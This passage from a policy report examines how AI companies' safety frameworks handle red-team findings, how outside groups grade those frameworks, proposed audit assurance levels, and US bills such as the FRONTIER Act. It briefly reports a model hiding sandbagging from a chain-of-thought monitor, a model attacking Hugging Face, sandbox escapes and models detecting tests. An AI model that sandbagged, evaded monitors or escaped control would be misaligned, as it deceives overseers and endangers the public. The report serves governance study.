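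The tiers for loss of control are mostly exploratory. A model in the middle tier does the work of a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. Astra could hide sandbagging from such a monitor when told to, which suggests that it may already meet part of this description. The framework does not specify a particular safeguard for that tier.

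### If red teaming defeats the safeguards before launch

None of the 12 company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined would automatically stop a release because of a measured result, such as a jailbreak success rate above 1 percent. This is true even if, a week before launch, outside testers find a universal jailbreak that gets detailed help with biological weapons. No company scored more than 10 percent for setting that kind of limit.

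Google DeepMind has the clearest rule in principle. Since February 2025, its framework has allowed general release of a model that reaches a misuse threshold only after an internal governance body judges the safety case adequate. The company is supposed to test the safeguards behind that case, and red teaming is one way to do so. A jailbreak that disproved the case should therefore delay the launch until the company fixed the safeguards or the argument. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind the highest score, 50 percent, for explaining how its safeguards would keep risk acceptable. They also found a lot of discretionary wording, and gave the company no more than 25 percent for its commitment to halt development if safeguards fall short.

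OpenAI's rule is that safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk, so a jailbreak is evidence that they may fall short but doesn't prove it. For example, the company released GPT-5.6 after mitigating the universal cyber jailbreaks it knew about. In September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI would "slow or stop" work on systems it couldn't sufficiently safeguard. The company's two-week pause in August makes this commitment more credible, but OpenAI still decides what is sufficient.

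Anthropic's 2025 policy was stricter about training than about release. If the company couldn't meet the required standard, such as AI Safety Level 3, it promised to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level. It would withdraw a released model only as a last resort, but it committed to pausing the training of more capable models if it couldn't protect them properly. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy removed the commitment to a unilateral pause.

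The main argument for dropping such a promise is that a company that stops alone falls behind while its competitors carry on, so the world may not become much safer. Anthropic already made this argument in its 2025 policy. It wrote that if a competitor released an equally dangerous model with weaker protections, Anthropic's own model would add little to the overall risk, so the company might lower its requirements.

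Stelling and colleagues object that several companies now measure their risk against their competitors', which could let standards fall across the industry. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. A panel of experts for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) called the weakened pledges a "moving goalpost", and the institute wants Anthropic to reverse its change.

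The companies still say they would support a pause, but the Future of Life Institute notes that their proposals depend on several companies in several countries stopping at the same time, on terms everyone can verify. The proposals don't define what would start or end a pause. Because the promise applies only if everyone else agrees, it does little to help outsiders predict how a company would respond to a bad red-team result.

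### How outsiders grade the rules

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 companies using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its decisions. One researcher scored the first three areas, a second scored governance, and two more reviewed the results. They scored firm promises higher than wording like "may consider".

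The median score was 18 percent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could have written much better frameworks using existing practices.

Scores for red teaming were especially low. No company got more than 10 percent for open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for kinds of danger nobody has listed yet instead of attacking a safeguard the company already knows it needs. No company got more than 10 percent for committing to update its risk models with red-team findings, either. The written rules therefore mostly left out the step that would have mattered for OpenAI in July, when its agents worked together in a way the responders hadn't expected.

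The institute's index, published in July 2026, used 37 indicators to grade nine companies on their actual practices as well as their frameworks. Staff collected public documents and survey answers up to June 3, and seven experts graded each company. The index reports only the averages.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks |
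|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |

Both assessments ranked Anthropic's framework first, but they graded different versions of it. Stelling and colleagues graded the 2025 version, which included the pause commitment that Anthropic's critics cared about most. The institute's panel graded version 3.0, which had removed it. An average over many criteria can stay high even when a developer drops an important commitment.

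Neither method shows whether a model is safe. Stelling and colleagues graded what the documents contain, so a company could score well with a capability threshold that is clearly stated but far too high. Companies also break their promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its evaluation results. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The index relies on the judgement of a small panel that includes the founder of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

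### Four levels of audit assurance

Auditors with access to a company's internal records could check much more than its published documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

At AAL-1, the auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. The proposal calls this level the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for all developers of the most capable models. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon.

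AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, the auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Getting there would take better access and new technical methods, such as ways to check sensitive records without copying them.

These levels help in judging how much assurance a clean report provides. Apollo gathered useful evidence about a few behaviours in its three days with Astra, but could hardly have established how OpenAI secured its research clusters. The assessors OpenAI began hosting in November may get closer to AAL-2, depending on how much they see.

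Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when their assumptions stop holding. For example, a finding that a sandbox is secure should lapse once an agent escapes from it. To keep auditors independent, the proposal would make them disclose financial ties and would prevent companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including Apollo, METR and Transluce, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits. The paper also recommends a separate body to police the auditors.

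### Who has to prove what

Safety cases start from the assumption that a system is dangerous until its developer shows otherwise. Two proposals for a US federal law depart from that assumption to different degrees.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, in July 2026. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to support the draft that led to the bill. The other proposal is a draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published on October 16. The table draws on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) and two reports about Anthropic's draft: Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) and Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026).

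| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the largest developers | Verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department | Evaluators who register with the department but certify themselves |
| Warning of an imminent catastrophe | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if the department petitions it |
| Who has to justify the block | The Secretary, at a hearing after issuing the order | The department, before the court issues an order |
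| State laws such as SB 53 | Overrides them on transparency, audits and incident reports | Does the same, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a very large developer to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards achieve "acceptable levels" of risk reduction. The Act defines this as a level at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. The developer wouldn't need the verifier's approval before each release.

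That cost-benefit test could allow a lot of danger. A hypothetical model expected to bring $20 billion in benefits could pass despite a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected loss is only $10 billion. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of one in ten million applied regardless of the benefits. The cost-benefit test accounts for what people would lose if a useful model stayed off the market, but it also lets a developer offset a risk to everyone with benefits that go mainly to its customers.

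If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could restrict its development, release or internal use for 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days. The government would still have to justify the order, but it could stop the model while the dispute continued. This power could have applied to the unreleased research model that attacked Hugging Face.

Anthropic's draft would require the government to prove its case before blocking a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim reports that the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and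 the public. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. If a model suspects a test in 96 percent of runs, neither its developer nor a government will easily prove whether it behaves well, so whichever has to prove its case will probably lose. Anthropic accepted this burden in 2025, when it applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out a dangerous ability. Under the company's draft bill, the same uncertainty would favour release.

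A red-team finding might not be enough to convince a court that harm is imminent. A universal jailbreak shows that attackers could misuse a model, but not that anyone is about to. The FRONTIER Act's wording is somewhat looser, because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A regulator could argue that the risk is present as soon as the jailbreak works.

One reasonable argument for involving a court is that an official who can block a model on short notice can also do so for political reasons or by mistake. In June, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release, and the Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. But a court case takes time, and the department would have to build its case about a model that the developer understands far better.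 Putting more of the burden of proof on the developer would give it a reason to share what it knows.

Critics also object to the lack of licensing for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators who certify themselves to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The department couldn't set standards for them later, so only Congress could tighten the rules. But Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research.

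The draft was also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position in June, when Quartz (2026) reported that the company wanted state rules to remain unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposals. After the leak, Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He added that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that Cimino's response addressed particular complaints but not the bill's central problem.

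A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closer to the assumption behind safety cases. It would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

All these proposals depend on tests that can support a decision. In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology warns that the most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that don't yet exist. The FRONTIER Act would have each verifier propose its own methods when it applies for a licence. That would let methods improve as models do, but two verifiers could reach different conclusions about the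 same model.

None of these bills is law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both houses pass it first.
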